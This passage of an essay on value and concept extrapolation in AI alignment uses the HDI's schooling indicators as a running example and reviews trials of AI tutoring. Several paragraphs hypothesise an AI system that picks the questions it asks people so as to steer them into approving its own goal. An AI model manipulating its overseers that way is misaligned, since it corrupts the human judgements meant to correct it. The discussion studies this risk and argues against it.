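The agent still values only the right end, as most people would expect. The sensor terms rule out a less plausible alternative that De Blanc mentions, in which the agent goes to the fourth cell from the left, where its old goal was, and stops one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. If φ sent the new fourth cell to the old fourth cell, the old model would predict with certainty that the agent saw the right end there. The agent sees neither end from that cell, so the divergence would be infinite.

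The middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, and φ splits it almost equally between two old cells. Simulation is less accurate there. An agent that steps right from the middle cell always arrives in the fourth, but the detour through the old model gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. De Blanc's observation that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it holds for the two ends, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. If the goal were to stand in the old second cell, the new middle cell would be worth about half as much as the new second cell, and it is hard to say whether that would be right.

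De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to finite state models, and the computation becomes unmanageable when they are large. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors are replaced, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the world changes continuously. The corridor was also an easy test, because a single sensor signal identified the goal in both models. The corridor agent stores its goal as a list of values for states. A present-day language model receives its goal as text instead, so the same problem would be a question about what the words mean.

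### A child who learns eight grades in four years

Schooling has no signal as clear as the end of a corridor. Take an invented example, a girl who has covered the content of eight school grades in four years with the help of an AI tutor. In the old model a child spends one year on each grade, so it contains the states "four years schooled" and "eight years schooled" but no state in which time and content differ. Suppose that φ maps her to "eight years" with a probability of 0.7 and to "four years" with a probability of 0.3. On the HDI's 18-year scale for expected schooling, she scores

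0.7 × 8/18 + 0.3 × 4/18 = 0.378

This is the score of a child with 6.8 years of schooling. Counting only content would give her 0.444, and counting only time would give her 0.222.

Data could supply the 0.7 in principle. Suppose that 80% of children with eight years of ordinary schooling pass a reading test, compared with 30% of those with four years and 65% of the fast learners. A mixture of 0.7 and 0.3 predicts the fast learners' result exactly. But suppose the researchers instead measure how many children work well in a group, and the figures are 70% of those with eight years, 50% of those with four, and 54% of the fast learners. The mixture that fits is then 0.2 and 0.8, and the girl's score falls to 0.267. If the researchers minimize the sum of the divergences for both outcomes, the probability for "eight years" is about 0.63. This is closer to 0.7 than to 0.2 only because the reading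 test separates the two groups of ordinary pupils more sharply, which has nothing to do with whether reading matters more than cooperation.

More data would make each of these figures more precise, but the researchers would still have to decide which outcomes to include. School also feeds many children, introduces them to people unlike their families and lets their parents go to work. In these respects the girl is like a child with four years of school. Someone has to decide how much each similarity counts before the method can produce a probability.

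The same gap appears in a stricter definition of translation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that turns the new model's description of each case into the old model's description. If the new model records the time a child has attended, t, and the grades she has covered, c, one such function is

years schooled = w × t + (1 − w) × c

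When every child took one year over each grade, t and c were equal, so this formula gave the right answer for any weight w. Past records therefore can't determine w. The girl has t = 4 and c = 8, so her schooling can come out anywhere from four years to eight, depending on w. A weight of 0.3 on time gives 6.8 years again. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), which is about translating between the world models of different people and machines, concludes more generally that no map preserves every feature. Deciding which features to preserve is then part of the design.

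Predicting the girl's future is also difficult. Four more years at her present pace would bring her total to sixteen grades' worth of content. The old model predicts a total of twelve years if she starts from "eight years schooled", or eight if she starts from "four", and no mixture of these starting states gives sixteen. She covers two of the old model's years in one, which is the problem of unequal time steps that de Blanc left unsolved.

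### When a translation is guaranteed

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when a concept is sure to survive a change of model. It imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, meaning that once the latent is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. Alice wants to be sure she can calculate her latent from Bob's, whichever one he has chosen.

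She can be certain of this only if her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy: either observation alone must be enough to determine it. For example, the temperature of a gas in a closed container can be determined from any sizeable part of the gas, and once it is known, the motions of molecules in one part provide almost no information about those in a distant part. Redundancy is necessary because Bob is free to use either observation itself as his latent. For Alice to recover her latent in both cases, each observation must contain it. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

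Let the two observations be a child's attendance register and exam results. In ordinary schools, both pointed to roughly the same number of years of schooling, so redundancy roughly held. For the girl with the tutor, the register points to four years and the exams to eight. If an AI system described pupils only by their exam results, nobody could work out from its model how long she had attended. Wentworth and Lorell's result shows that UNDP could no longer count on translation in such a case, although translation would still be possible, since another system might happen to keep both facts.

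The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree about what they will observe. A model fitted to ordinary schools and a model fitted to AI tutors predict different observations, because the tutors have changed the relationship between registers and exam results. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the HDI's problem, which comes from a change in the world rather than from a better theory of the same world.

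### Broken correlations, borderline cases and lost categories

This makes it doubtful that a change in an indicator's meaning is an ontological crisis. De Blanc's agent was wrong about the corridor from the start, and he expected the two models to be similar because both described the same reality. UNDP, however, was not wrong in 1990 about what a year of schooling was. If children start to learn in another way, the old records will remain correct, and only the new cases will need translating.

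How well the term "ontological crisis" fits depends on how much has changed. If pupils attend school but learn nothing, years of schooling no longer correlate with learning, but the categories are intact. Statisticians can still count years at school and test separately for learning. A girl who goes to school two mornings a week and spends the rest of her time with a tutor is a borderline case. Plenty of children still clearly attend school and plenty clearly do not, so a convention, such as counting her as half enrolled, might be enough. The term fits best if enrolment and grades disappear and people study on and off throughout their lives, because the category itself is then gone. The question of how many years of schooling someone has had would have no answer until somebody decided what to count instead.

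In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong, a researcher who works on concept extrapolation, places all changes to a world model on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change of ontology. He uses the term model splintering for the breakdown of features and concepts in the move to a new world model, and it covers the whole range. His example of an extreme change is the loss of the four elements of ancient Greek physics. Modern science has no real successor to the Greek concepts of air and fire, although some predictions people made with them still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond would sink. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that he still talks about air and fire and can usually recognise them. Armstrong asked whether the gas around another planet would count as air. "Years of schooling" could similarly stay clear when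 people talk about their grandparents but become useless for describing their children.

Filan also pointed out that something about the world is always new. The blockchain that records Bitcoin transactions gets longer almost every day, so any goal could in theory mean one thing until the blockchain passes its present length and the opposite afterwards. Armstrong accepted that splintering never stops, but he would ignore such a reversal unless some evidence suggested it. He also conceded that people use their own judgement to decide which new features are relevant. That makes the continuum less useful in practice, because it gives no way to measure how far along it a given change in schooling lies.

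Some critics ask what model splintering adds to underspecification, a familiar problem in machine learning. A model is underspecified when many other models fit its training data but would behave differently elsewhere. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour 2021) discusses a closely related phenomenon, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict equally well but use the data in substantially different ways. This makes it hard to automate a decision based on any one of them. One critic gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. It may learn to go by colour and then fail on a white cat. The program's ontology has not changed, and nobody doubts what a cat is. The same is true of pupils who learn nothing at school, so the critics are right about broken correlations. The unknown weight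 w is also a plain case of underspecification.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that some changes go deeper and make the wording of the goal ambiguous. Suppose developers train an AI system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparency" can now mean clarity or faithfulness, and the original training did not distinguish between them. Spizzirri thinks that retraining on new human judgements would not help, because people would express those judgements in the old vocabulary. This is too strong, since people who have noticed the two meanings can name them and ask about each. Until they notice, though, collecting more judgements about whether explanations are transparent will not separate the two meanings.

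The HDI's two schooling indicators, applied exactly as published, can already diverge in this way for the same education. If every child in a country finished eight grades in four years and then left school, expected years of schooling, which is calculated from enrolment, would be 4. Once those children were 25, their mean years of schooling would be 8 if calculated from surveys that ask only for the highest level completed, unless statisticians had changed how they convert levels into years.

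## How can a concept be extended beyond the cases that defined it?

A statistician who gets 4 years of schooling from one indicator and 8 from the other, for the same education, cannot settle the matter by going back to old records, because both definitions fitted them. Concept extrapolation is meant for situations like this. Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman divide the subject into four terms, two for the problem and two for the response:

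| | Any concept | A concept used as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The old version breaks down in a new world model | Model splintering | Value splintering |
| Someone extends it to the new model | Concept extrapolation | Value extrapolation |

The goals in the right-hand column are harder because nobody can drop them. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, points out that scientists refined the concept of heat and gave up vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special force. But if "suffering" turns out to be a clumsy way of describing brains, an AI system with the goal of preventing human suffering still has to find something in its new model for that goal to refer to.

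### Concepts as bundles of features

Armstrong treats happiness as a label for features that usually occur together. Happy people smile, say they are happy when asked, and have characteristic levels of certain brain chemicals. They are also living creatures with a continuous sense of who they are, which everyone takes for granted. These features don't always occur together. Someone with frozen face muscles may be happy without smiling, and someone who cannot form new memories may enjoy an afternoon and forget it by evening. A computer program that prints "I am happy" forever has only one of these features. Armstrong is inclined to count the person with amnesia as happy and to find a different word for the program, but he regards both as judgement calls.

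A badly drawn definition of happiness is a nuisance when the word only describes people, but in an AI system's goal it determines whose happiness matters. A system whose definition left out people with amnesia would be free to sacrifice their happiness to anything else it was pursuing.

"Eight years of schooling" also refers to a bundle of correlated features. A child with eight years of schooling had usually spent that time among other children, learned from adults, covered eight grades and received a certificate. On this view, most labels stop working when the features behind them no longer occur together, which is why Armstrong puts a broken correlation and a lost category on the same scale.

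### Features, environments and probabilities

To describe splintering precisely, Armstrong writes a model of the world as

M = (F, E, Q)

F is a set of features, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas. E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. Q is a probability distribution, and Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability of some facts, E₁, once others, E₂, are known.

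In the ideal gas law, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and Q lets someone who knows three of them work out the fourth. E covers ordinary conditions but not extreme ones, where the law fails. A better model adds a feature for the space the molecules take up, which differs between nitrogen and oxygen. Armstrong calls the new model a refinement if it covers every environment the old one covered and improves on it in some way, such as accuracy. A map, q, takes each environment in the new model to one in the old model by dropping the added feature.

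This framework compares one imperfect model with the next, without referring to a perfect one. Armstrong thinks alignment researchers have paid too little attention to the transition between models. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, would go from classical to quantum physics by shifting its confidence from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. Its calculations would not mark this shift as one that might have changed the meaning of a goal.

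Now suppose that the old model comes with a reward, R, defined on its features. The new model needs a reward R* that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

R*(e) = R(q(e))

There are usually many ways to satisfy this equation. Armstrong borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a factory sorts red, smooth cubes that stay dark from blue, furry eggs that glow. If the old reward was the number of red objects, the new one could be

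R* = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1

where each word stands for the number of objects with that feature. As long as every red object is also smooth, cubic and dark, and the reverse, all these rewards give the same total. Adding features to the model therefore does no harm by itself. The trouble starts with a red, furry cube. Q(smooth | red) is then less than 1, the count of red objects differs from the count of smooth ones, and the reward has splintered. The weight w between time at school and grades covered had the same freedom, and the fast learner was the equivalent of the furry cube.

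The equation also allows rewards that nobody would take seriously, such as the number of red objects except for one particular cube. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" versions, which come close to the old reward on the old cases and can be defined simply in terms of the new features. A reward splinters if two natural versions clearly disagree. He admits that words like "simple" are imprecise. A rule that is simple in terms of temperature may be complicated in terms of departures from normal temperature, so whether a version counts as natural can depend on how someone describes the world.

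The order in which a system meets new cases and learns new features also matters. Suppose a system that records only colour moves from the factory to a place where colour and shape vary independently. It keeps counting red objects, eggs as well as cubes. When it later learns to recognise shapes, its long record of counting both makes the reward seem unambiguous. If it had learned about shapes at the factory, it would have detected that the reward might be for cubes. Armstrong concludes that a system should check each new model against the original cases, not against its own latest reinterpretation. A statistics office could drift in the same way if it repeatedly revised a definition by consulting only the previous version.

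### When the readings call for different actions

Candidate readings can differ as definitions without giving conflicting advice. Armstrong proposes a measure of how far they conflict in practice. Each candidate reward r gets a weight for how well it fits,

f(r) = exp(−d(r) − c(r))

where d is its distance from the known rewards in the original cases and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the highest value of r that any plan can be expected to achieve. The measure is

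Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r)

The first term allows a separate ideal plan for each reading. The second is the best that a single plan can do for the weighted mixture. Here are three invented plans for a country's schools, with two readings of "years of schooling" that get a weight of one half each:

| Plan | Years at school | Grades covered | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer schooling | 12 | 8 | 10 | 96 |
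| AI tutors in schools | 9 | 12 | 10.5 | 108 |
| AI tutors at home | 2 | 20 | 11 | 40 |

The best plan for time at school scores 12 and the best plan for content scores 20, so the first term is their average, 16. No single plan averages more than 11, so the measure is 5. If every plan spent one year on each grade, the same plan would be best on both readings. The measure would then be zero, and nobody would need to choose between the readings. Armstrong suggests that the system should treat its goal as splintered once the measure passes some threshold. However, the result depends on the units. Years and grades are easy to compare, but a reading in exam marks would first have to be put on a comparable scale.

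### Listing, combining and asking

Once a system has noticed that features have separated, it has to list the possible extensions. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a task in which every picture shows either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each small curve of each digit would sort the pictures equally well, so there are hundreds of possible rules. If the system then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, the two rules worth considering are "go by the top" and "go by the bottom". Pictures with the left half of one digit joined to the right half of another would have suggested different rules. New cases therefore help determine which rules belong on the list, even while they are unlabelled.

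Armstrong considers it harder to generate the right interpretation of a goal than to choose it from a set of candidates. An AI system that learns from videos of happy people might interpret its goal as making more such videos, which fits its training perfectly. He believes, but has not proved, that a system with a good model of the world would also generate the interpretation "make actual people happy" without much trouble, since real people's happiness explains the videos far better than stock prices do. He thinks that having both interpretations solves most of the problem.

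The system can then choose one reading or combine several. A plain average of the two schooling readings favours tutors at home, where children spend only two years at school. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the readings instead, which ranks the plans by the product of the readings and favours tutors in schools. Logarithms build in diminishing returns, so a huge score on one reading can't make up for a score near zero on another. He argues this suits human values. People disagree about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but hardly any of their answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people.

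This fails when one reading is the exact reverse of another. Filan pointed out that the two then have nothing in common to compromise on, and that their average is zero. Armstrong replied that a value is no more likely to suddenly vanish than to suddenly double, so strange readings tend to cancel out and leave the ordinary one in place. When Filan asked why those two are equally likely, Armstrong appealed to a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that favours simple readings, readings that behave like the rest of human values, and readings that agree with people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what their preferences should be. He described the conservative combination as a placeholder for a fuller method.

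It is easy to interpret an extra year of school in opposite ways once a child has learned the material. The year may still be good for her because of the company and the meals, or it may be bad for her because she could spend the time on something else. When each grade took a year, nobody had to decide which was true of a child who had finished early. A prior against sudden reversals would not help much with that decision, because both views are sensible.

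If no combination is acceptable, the system can be cautious. Some other designs for cautious AI systems have an adjustable level of caution, with little guidance on how to set it. Armstrong would tie caution to splintering, so that a system becomes cautious only when its readings diverge.

The system can also ask people what they mean. The most useful questions separate readings that fit the old cases well but call for different plans, such as whether time with other children matters for its own sake. But a capable system may be able to predict which answer each question will lead people to give. By choosing the question, it would then choose its own goal and get people to approve it. Armstrong suggests giving the system examples of manipulative and honest questions to learn from. He concedes that a still more capable system could influence those examples too, and would eventually have to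 rely on its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution. In the interview he calls asking people a stopgap for current systems.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reaches a similar view by considering the concept of manipulation. An AI system trying to avoid manipulating people may face cases that are too complicated for them to understand, or that leave no time to consult them. Explaining the case may also be the problem, if people would approve after one honest-looking explanation but refuse after another. Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation of people by AI systems could be a catastrophe, so he would not put off clarifying this concept.

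### Objectives that nobody stated

All these steps start from a named goal. In an earlier scheme, Armstrong tried to recover the goals that people leave out. His example is a car whose AI system is told to reach the airport as fast as possible. Speed is the stated objective, but the unstated ones, which include keeping the passengers alive and obeying traffic rules, are often more important. Everything else is a free variable, which people do not care about for its own sake. The unstated objectives need attention because optimising the stated ones can push them to their lowest possible values, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof about unnamed attributes shows.

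Armstrong wanted the system to learn the unstated objectives by watching human drivers. The technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In a common version the reward has the form

R(s, a) = α · Φ(s, a)

where Φ is a list of features of taking action a in situation s, and α gives the weight of each feature. The stated objectives would constrain the weights, and the drivers' behaviour would supply the rest.

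He identifies two ways this can fail. First, the system may add spurious objectives. Every successful trip to the airport emits some carbon dioxide, so the system may conclude that the drivers were trying to emit it. Second, the system cannot learn about anything that never varied in the examples. If no driver crashed or slowed down to avoid a crash, nothing in the data indicates that the passengers' survival matters.

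Avoiding one of these failures can lead to the other. Every successful trip produced emissions and kept the passengers alive. A system that adopts whatever was always present as a goal will protect the passengers but also pursue emissions, while one that ignores such features will do neither. The examples alone cannot show which feature matters. The history of development leaves a similar gap. Most countries that became richer, healthier and better schooled burned more fuel along the way, and nearly all their children learned from human teachers. An AI system could not tell from those records that the fuel was only a means, or whether the teachers were too.

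Armstrong's main remedy for spurious objectives is to include examples of bad driving. Bad trips also produce carbon dioxide, so the system can infer that emissions don't make a trip good. The designers would have to label these examples as mistakes, or the system might interpret them as attempts to kill the passengers. For features that are the same in every example, he proposes that the system ask about possible objectives or study examples from very different settings, including imaginary ones. Asking works for simple matters, such as whether a heart should keep beating, but much less well for health or well-being.

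In later work he considered protecting everything that was typical of the original cases. One version adds a second reward,

R + λ·log Q(e)

where λ is a positive weight. The logarithm falls as an environment becomes less probable under the old model, so the system loses reward for making the world unusual. This would discourage a system from replacing people with cheerful robots, even if none of its examples had mentioned robots. But Armstrong thinks it is almost certainly too restrictive. It would also penalise AI tutors, or a child unlike any in the examples, simply for being new. He suggests letting chosen features vary freely, which requires somebody to choose them.

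One idea in the scheme for handling a change of ontology is for the system to use its old model, just before adopting the new one, to generate examples of what it would have done. Any that are still possible in the new model can then serve as examples of good behaviour, even if nobody can translate the old goal directly. The system would still inherit the gaps in the old examples.

### The 2026 programme

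In August 2026 Armstrong set out a plan to work on the problem full time, through a research group or a company. He now uses the term "value generalisation", which means much the same as "value extrapolation". The *Value Generalisation Program* aims for AI systems that can apply human values in situations new to both people and machines.

The plan has three components. The system must recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters to its values, since almost every situation is new in some way. It must establish which features to use in deciding what to do. Then it must reach a good decision and repeat the process to criticise and improve it, with outside help.

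*Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, another of the programme's posts, illustrates the second component with a story about the philosopher Diogenes. Plato is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes is said to have responded by holding up a plucked chicken. People side with Diogenes because they can see the chicken. If someone had described Diogenes as gripping a small, pale fellow who was too stupid to be human, they would probably have objected that small, pale and stupid people are still people. They would have reasoned correctly from a wrong description. Armstrong gave this version to a language model, which took the fellow for a human. A reader fairly objected that people at the scene could see far more than the model could learn from a few words. Still, a system often has to decide whether to trust a description, which someone may have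 written to mislead.

The same post distinguishes three ways of extending a concept. In naive generalisation, a system keeps applying whatever rule it has learned, such as telling cats from dogs by colour. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it. Armstrong is aiming for explicit generalisation, in which the system extends concepts reliably by itself and human oversight is useful but no longer essential.

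He insists on the word "explicit" because an AI system may know what people would want and still do something else. A mechanism that only improves the system's understanding of human values would not prevent this, so the mechanism has to be part of how the system sets its goals. Carlsmith makes the same distinction between capability and disposition. He expects advanced AI systems to become capable of extending concepts as people would, more or less by default, and thinks the main challenge is getting them to do it.

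Armstrong is less confident about capability. He claims that only humans have strong generalisation, his term for the ability to work and plan in unfamiliar situations without losing track of what is going on. This is his most doubtful claim. One reader argued that language models do generalise less well than people, but that the gap is smaller than many suppose. Another objection is that the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they should be able to extend human values about as far as humans can. Armstrong says that the programme does not depend on the claim, and he thinks the work is more urgent if AI systems are already learning to generalise.

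He also claims that research on value generalisation would make AI systems more capable, but that more capable systems would not automatically have better values. He calls this unfortunate, and it counts against the programme. The research would increase capability because a system extending a value must understand which features of the world go together and how they might separate, and that understanding is useful for any purpose. He concludes that the research should happen early, while systems are weaker and easier to control.

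Armstrong also favours a company over an academic group, because a company can keep dangerous results private. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. He doubts that this is enough, since investors and staff would resent a board that cost them money, and the board would have little real power if employees could easily continue the work elsewhere. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the method works. When a reader asked how anyone would verify that such a system was pursuing the right goals, Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation would make it possible to test this and partly to prove it. No such theory exists yet. He accepts that the plan rests on a judgement that these problems are really one problem, and that the way to find out is to try.

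### Whether there is a right extension

The main objection to extending concepts is that several extensions may be equally good. The old idea of temperature has at least two modern versions, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold, and neither is the single correct extension. With values, there is also no experiment to decide between extensions. In Carlsmith's example, different ways of refining the same moral outlook could permit or forbid using pigs in medical research, and he doubts that one of them is objectively correct. He suspects that whether a concept survives a change of scientific ontology also has no objectively correct answer, and may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using it.

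People can still care a lot about which extension an AI system adopts. Carlsmith thinks they may want it to reason as they do because that way of reasoning is theirs, even though they could not describe it very well. This limits what we can learn by asking them. A question can reveal a settled preference that nobody has written down, but if people have no settled preference, the question may create one, and its wording could determine which.

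Armstrong replies that the aim is to find an acceptable extension, and there may be many. His favourite example is the American declaration that all men are created equal. The men who wrote it did not have votes for women in mind, yet he sees the suffragettes' cause as a fairly direct extension of their words. He grants that people who started again from the same feelings about fairness might arrive at something other than legal equality. He adds that people can sometimes avoid a hard case by not creating it. The example is encouraging, but it was chosen with hindsight, and the people who consider the extension direct are those who approve of the result.

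Carlsmith also thinks we can worry less because less may be at stake as cases get further from the familiar ones. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, because the features that make it doubtful also make it matter less. He adds that a concept has to withstand only as much pressure as a system actually puts on it, and that a system that merely tries to be honest will run into fewer strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. This argument works well for rare cases but less well for schooling, where a new way of learning could become the normal one. Being able to read matters as much for a child who learns from an AI tutor as for any other child, however poorly her education fits the old definition of schooling.

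A related objection is that choosing between extensions may require values that are not in the data. Armstrong largely agrees. He has argued in earlier work that nobody can derive a person's values from their behaviour without first making some assumptions. These can come from people's meta-preferences, or from programmers, who may not notice that they are supplying them. For example, a programmer who writes a rule that treats list articles as clickbait has judged what is good for readers, though the rule looks purely technical. Carlsmith adds that people may differ both in their values and in how they would refine them.

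Whoever supplies the assumptions must also decide how firmly to hold them. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes this choice as a trade-off between fixed values, which may lock in a mistake, and changeable values, which may drift until nobody would recognise them. The essay proposes keeping a few fundamentals constant and revising the rest. But the data do not identify those fundamentals either. For example, one parent might insist that every child learns to read, by whatever method, while another might insist that children grow up in one another's company, whatever they learn.

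## What does a year of schooling measure once learning no longer needs a school?

Parents who mainly want their child to learn to read usually choose the same school as parents who mainly want their child to grow up among other children, because a school year provides both. During that year a pupil also spends time in class, gains knowledge, moves closer to a certificate that employers recognise, and learns to get along with people she did not choose, and someone looks after her while her parents work. In a good school she also learns to follow an argument and to judge what politicians tell her, which she will need to take part in public life.

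The HDI's two schooling indicators measure only parts of this bundle. Expected years of schooling counts time, while mean years, which is often based on the highest level people finished, is closer to a count of certificates. UNDP relies on the rest of the bundle accompanying them.

### Years and learning before AI

In many countries, years at school were a poor guide to learning long before AI tutors existed. Surveys of women around the world found that fewer than half of those who had completed only six years of school could read a single sentence, according to Devex's *2 things the World Bank's human capital index gets right on education*. Filmer, Rogers and colleagues, in *Learning-Adjusted Years of Schooling (LAYS)*, therefore proposed a measure that combines the number of years with how much pupils learn. The World Bank's formula, which appears in Our World in Data's *Learning-adjusted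 years of school* (2025), is

learning-adjusted years = expected years of school × average test score / 625

The Bank converts scores from different international and regional tests to a common scale, on which 625 is a very high score. If children in a country can expect 12 years of school and score 450 on average, they get 12 × 450 / 625, or 8.6 learning-adjusted years.

The Bank now uses this measure in its Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+), a 2026 expansion of an older index. Decerf, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *HCI Plus Methodology*, define human capital as the health, knowledge, skills and resilience that people accumulate over a lifetime. The index adds up scores for health, education and employment to a maximum of 325, and each point represents about 1% of expected lifetime earnings. The World Bank's *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026) gives the education score as

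12 × (preschool years + school years) × test score / 625 + 64 × share of young adults who complete tertiary education

The education component of the Human Capital Index Plus counts at most one year of preschool, 12 years of school and a tertiary share of one half, for a maximum of 188. Each learning-adjusted year has a weight of 12 because the World Bank assumes that it raises earnings by 12%. The Bank's *Reproducibility Package for the Human Capital Index Plus* gives a range of 9% to 12% for the research estimates, so the Bank chose the top of the range.

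Nepal's education score is 83. Dividing by 12 gives 6.9, so a child in Nepal can expect at most 6.9 learning-adjusted years out of a possible 13, and fewer if any of the score comes from university degrees. UNDP reports 13.8 expected years of schooling for Nepal, including higher education. Viet Nam and South Africa have similar incomes per person, but Viet Nam scores 124 for education and South Africa 81.

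Learning-adjusted years improve on plain years, but they do not settle what a school year is for. The test scores come from particular grades and subjects, so a year in which students learned nothing would still raise the total if it came after the tested grades. The Center for Global Development likes the idea but does not consider the measure robust enough for funders to rely on. The HCI+ also weights learning by its effect on earnings, whereas Haq and Sen cared about what people can do. Being able to follow a political argument counts in the HCI+ only if it raises test scores or employment.

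Some researchers already use a "year" of schooling to mean an amount of learning, however long the child takes to acquire it. *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (2023) applies learning-adjusted years to individual programmes and finds that the most cost-effective can deliver the equivalent of more than three years of high-quality education for as little as $100 per child.

### How much pupils learn from AI tutors

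AI could loosen the link between time and learning much further. Recent trials give some idea of how far this has gone, although they all either added AI to ordinary teaching or tested it in short sessions, rather than replacing school.

The largest of the favourable trials covered 7,200 university students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and randomly assigned the classes to start using them either at once or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 63% of it. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Attendance and other measures of engagement did not detectably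 change, so students seem to have learned more from the same amount of schooling, a gain that would not show up in a count of years.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gave 211 undergraduates at most 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher than those who were not on a test taken without it, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who asked the AI to explain things and faded among those who had it write for them. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the main result, because students chose how to use the tool and only 9% of the AI users had it write for them.

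AI tutors can also match human ones over a single hour. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Some had an AI tutor, some had a human tutor, and a control group watched unrelated videos. On a test immediately after the session, the AI-tutored students improved by about 6 percentage points more than the control group, or one and a half to two questions out of 27. Their gains were statistically equivalent to those from human tutoring overall and in mathematics, but the researchers could not establish equivalence in the verbal section. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session.

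Younger pupils may need more from a tutor than explanations. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools, in which human tutors checked every message the AI drafted. After this supervised tutoring, pupils solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone, though the interval for the difference just includes zero. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no change. They most often stepped in because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and about a fifth of their edits changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet returning pupils by name, which the AI could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

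In other trials, students did worse. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes a trial in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils to practise mathematics with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their usual materials. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test taken without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test. Practice scores were a poor guide to what either group had learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) lists similar results, including an experiment in which programmers with AI access gained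 less mastery of an unfamiliar software library.

Hints and teacher involvement do not guarantee success either. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. Instructors chose the tutor's course materials and could set it to coach students instead of answering directly. When sections of the same course were compared, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online course activities by 0.90 SD. Students who used the tutor were also more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions. Li and colleagues attribute their positive result to letting instructors design the AI, but instructors in the Liu and Sweet trial had some control too. The results may differ partly because final grades usually include coursework, while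 Li and colleagues counted only exams taken without AI.

Many pupils with access to an AI tutor hardly use it and gain little knowledge from it. *One Click Away* (Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, 2026) reports on a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about as much as from Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly every pupil tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Among students left to use an AI platform entirely on their own, 40% to 47% never did, according to a Stanford research brief summarised in Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026).

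Together, the trials make it credible that AI can raise learning per hour, but they are far from showing that children could learn as much in half the school time. Several used models that are now old. Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and so did Liu and colleagues. A newer model would probably explain things better, but it would also be better at doing pupils' homework for them.

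### The same learning in half the time

Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 75 years, 12 expected and 9 mean years of schooling, and an income of $15,000 per person. Its indices are 0.846 for health, 0.633 for education and 0.757 for income, which give an HDI of 0.7402. If AI tutors let people learn the same material in half the time, and both schooling figures fall by half, the education index drops to 0.317 and the HDI to 0.5875.

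The country's HDI falls by the equivalent of about 30 years of progress at the world's pre-2020 pace, although its people know as much as before. Gains in health and income could not make up the loss. Even if life expectancy then rose to 85 and income to $75,000, the HDI would reach only 0.682.

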